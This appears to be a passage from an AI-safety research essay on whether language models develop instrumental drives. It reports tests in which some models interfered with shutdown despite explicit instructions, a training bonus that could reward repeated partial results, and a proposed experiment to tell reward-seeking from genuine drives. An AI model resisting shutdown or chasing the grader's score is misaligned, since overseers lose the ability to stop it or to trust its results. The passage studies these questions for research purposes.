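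Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that the model may just have been confused about which instruction took priority, since it had also been told to finish the problems. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it stopped resisting. This suggests that the model had reasoned from its task that it should stay on. Palisade replied with further tests in which some models interfered with the shutdown despite explicit instructions not to.

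Clear instructions are a fair way to test whether a model still wants something after being told that the want is unwelcome. But a model can also infer from them that it is being watched, which is partly why Højmark and colleagues avoided them. A cleaner version of the persistence test would announce the shutdown after the last problem, when staying on no longer helps with anything. If a model resisted then, it would be hard to explain its resistance as an attempt to follow orders.

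### Rewarding exploration on purpose

Some developers give language models an exploration bonus during training. In Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), *RetroAgent*, a language model reviews each of its own attempts and estimates what share of the subtasks it completed. In an online shop, for instance, it may have found the right item but failed to buy it. Call this share φ. The attempt then earns

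bonus = φ − Φ, or nothing if that is negative

where Φ is the best average success rate the model has previously reached on that task. If φ is 0.6 and Φ is 0.25, the bonus is 0.35. Once the model has succeeded in 60 percent of its attempts, the same partial result earns nothing. If it reaches 100 percent, the bonus is gone for good.

The system did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on four tests, by 27.1 percent on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and 8.9 percent on MineSweeper. The improvement can't all be attributed to the bonus, because the system also writes down lessons from earlier attempts and looks them up later.

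Rewarding exploration like this doesn't necessarily leave a model with a wish to explore, because the network keeps only the habits that led to the bonus. Those habits may be specific, such as checking another cupboard when the first is empty. The bonus also shrinks as the model improves, so by the end of training a needless detour brings no extra reward. Further training should remove detours that cause failures, but the Price equation suggests that harmless ones may linger.

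The bonus doesn't fade on a task that the model never completes. Φ counts only complete successes, so it stays at zero, but φ counts partial progress, so the same partial result can get 0.6 again and again. The bonus can therefore reward repeated partial behavior, although Zhang, Liu and colleagues say that it encourages improvement instead. The danger is limited because their training method compares attempts at the same task, and if every attempt gets 0.6, none is reinforced. But a model that sometimes got less would still learn to get 0.6 reliably, and would then resemble the Atari agent that stayed at the top of its ladder.

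### The missing experiment

None of these studies changes both how much computation a model has and how varied its training is, then makes a means useless and counts how often the model still pursues it. Researchers could do this with small language models. They would invent an object with a meaningless name, so that the models had no associations with it from human writing, and make it useful in 100, 95 or 80 percent of the training environments. They would also vary the number of environments and how long the model could reason before each move. Testing every combination of three settings for each of these three factors would require training 27 models.

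In the test, the object would do nothing, the model would be told this in its instructions, and fetching the object would take a few moves. An equally distant object that had never been useful would provide the baseline that the 17 percent figure lacks. Testing copies from several stages of training would show whether the pursuit grew with reinforcement. Continuing to train some of the models after the object became useless would show how quickly the pursuit faded.

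If drives exist because they save computation, the models with the least room to reason should fetch the useless object most often. If van der Weij and colleagues are right about variety, a preference for an object that helps in only some environments should weaken as the number of environments grows. To test whether models pursue reward in general, the researchers could add Højmark and colleagues' documents to convince some of them that the grader still gives points for the object. A model that fetched the object only when it expected points would be pursuing the score. If it fetched the object whether or not it expected points, it would have something much closer to a drive.
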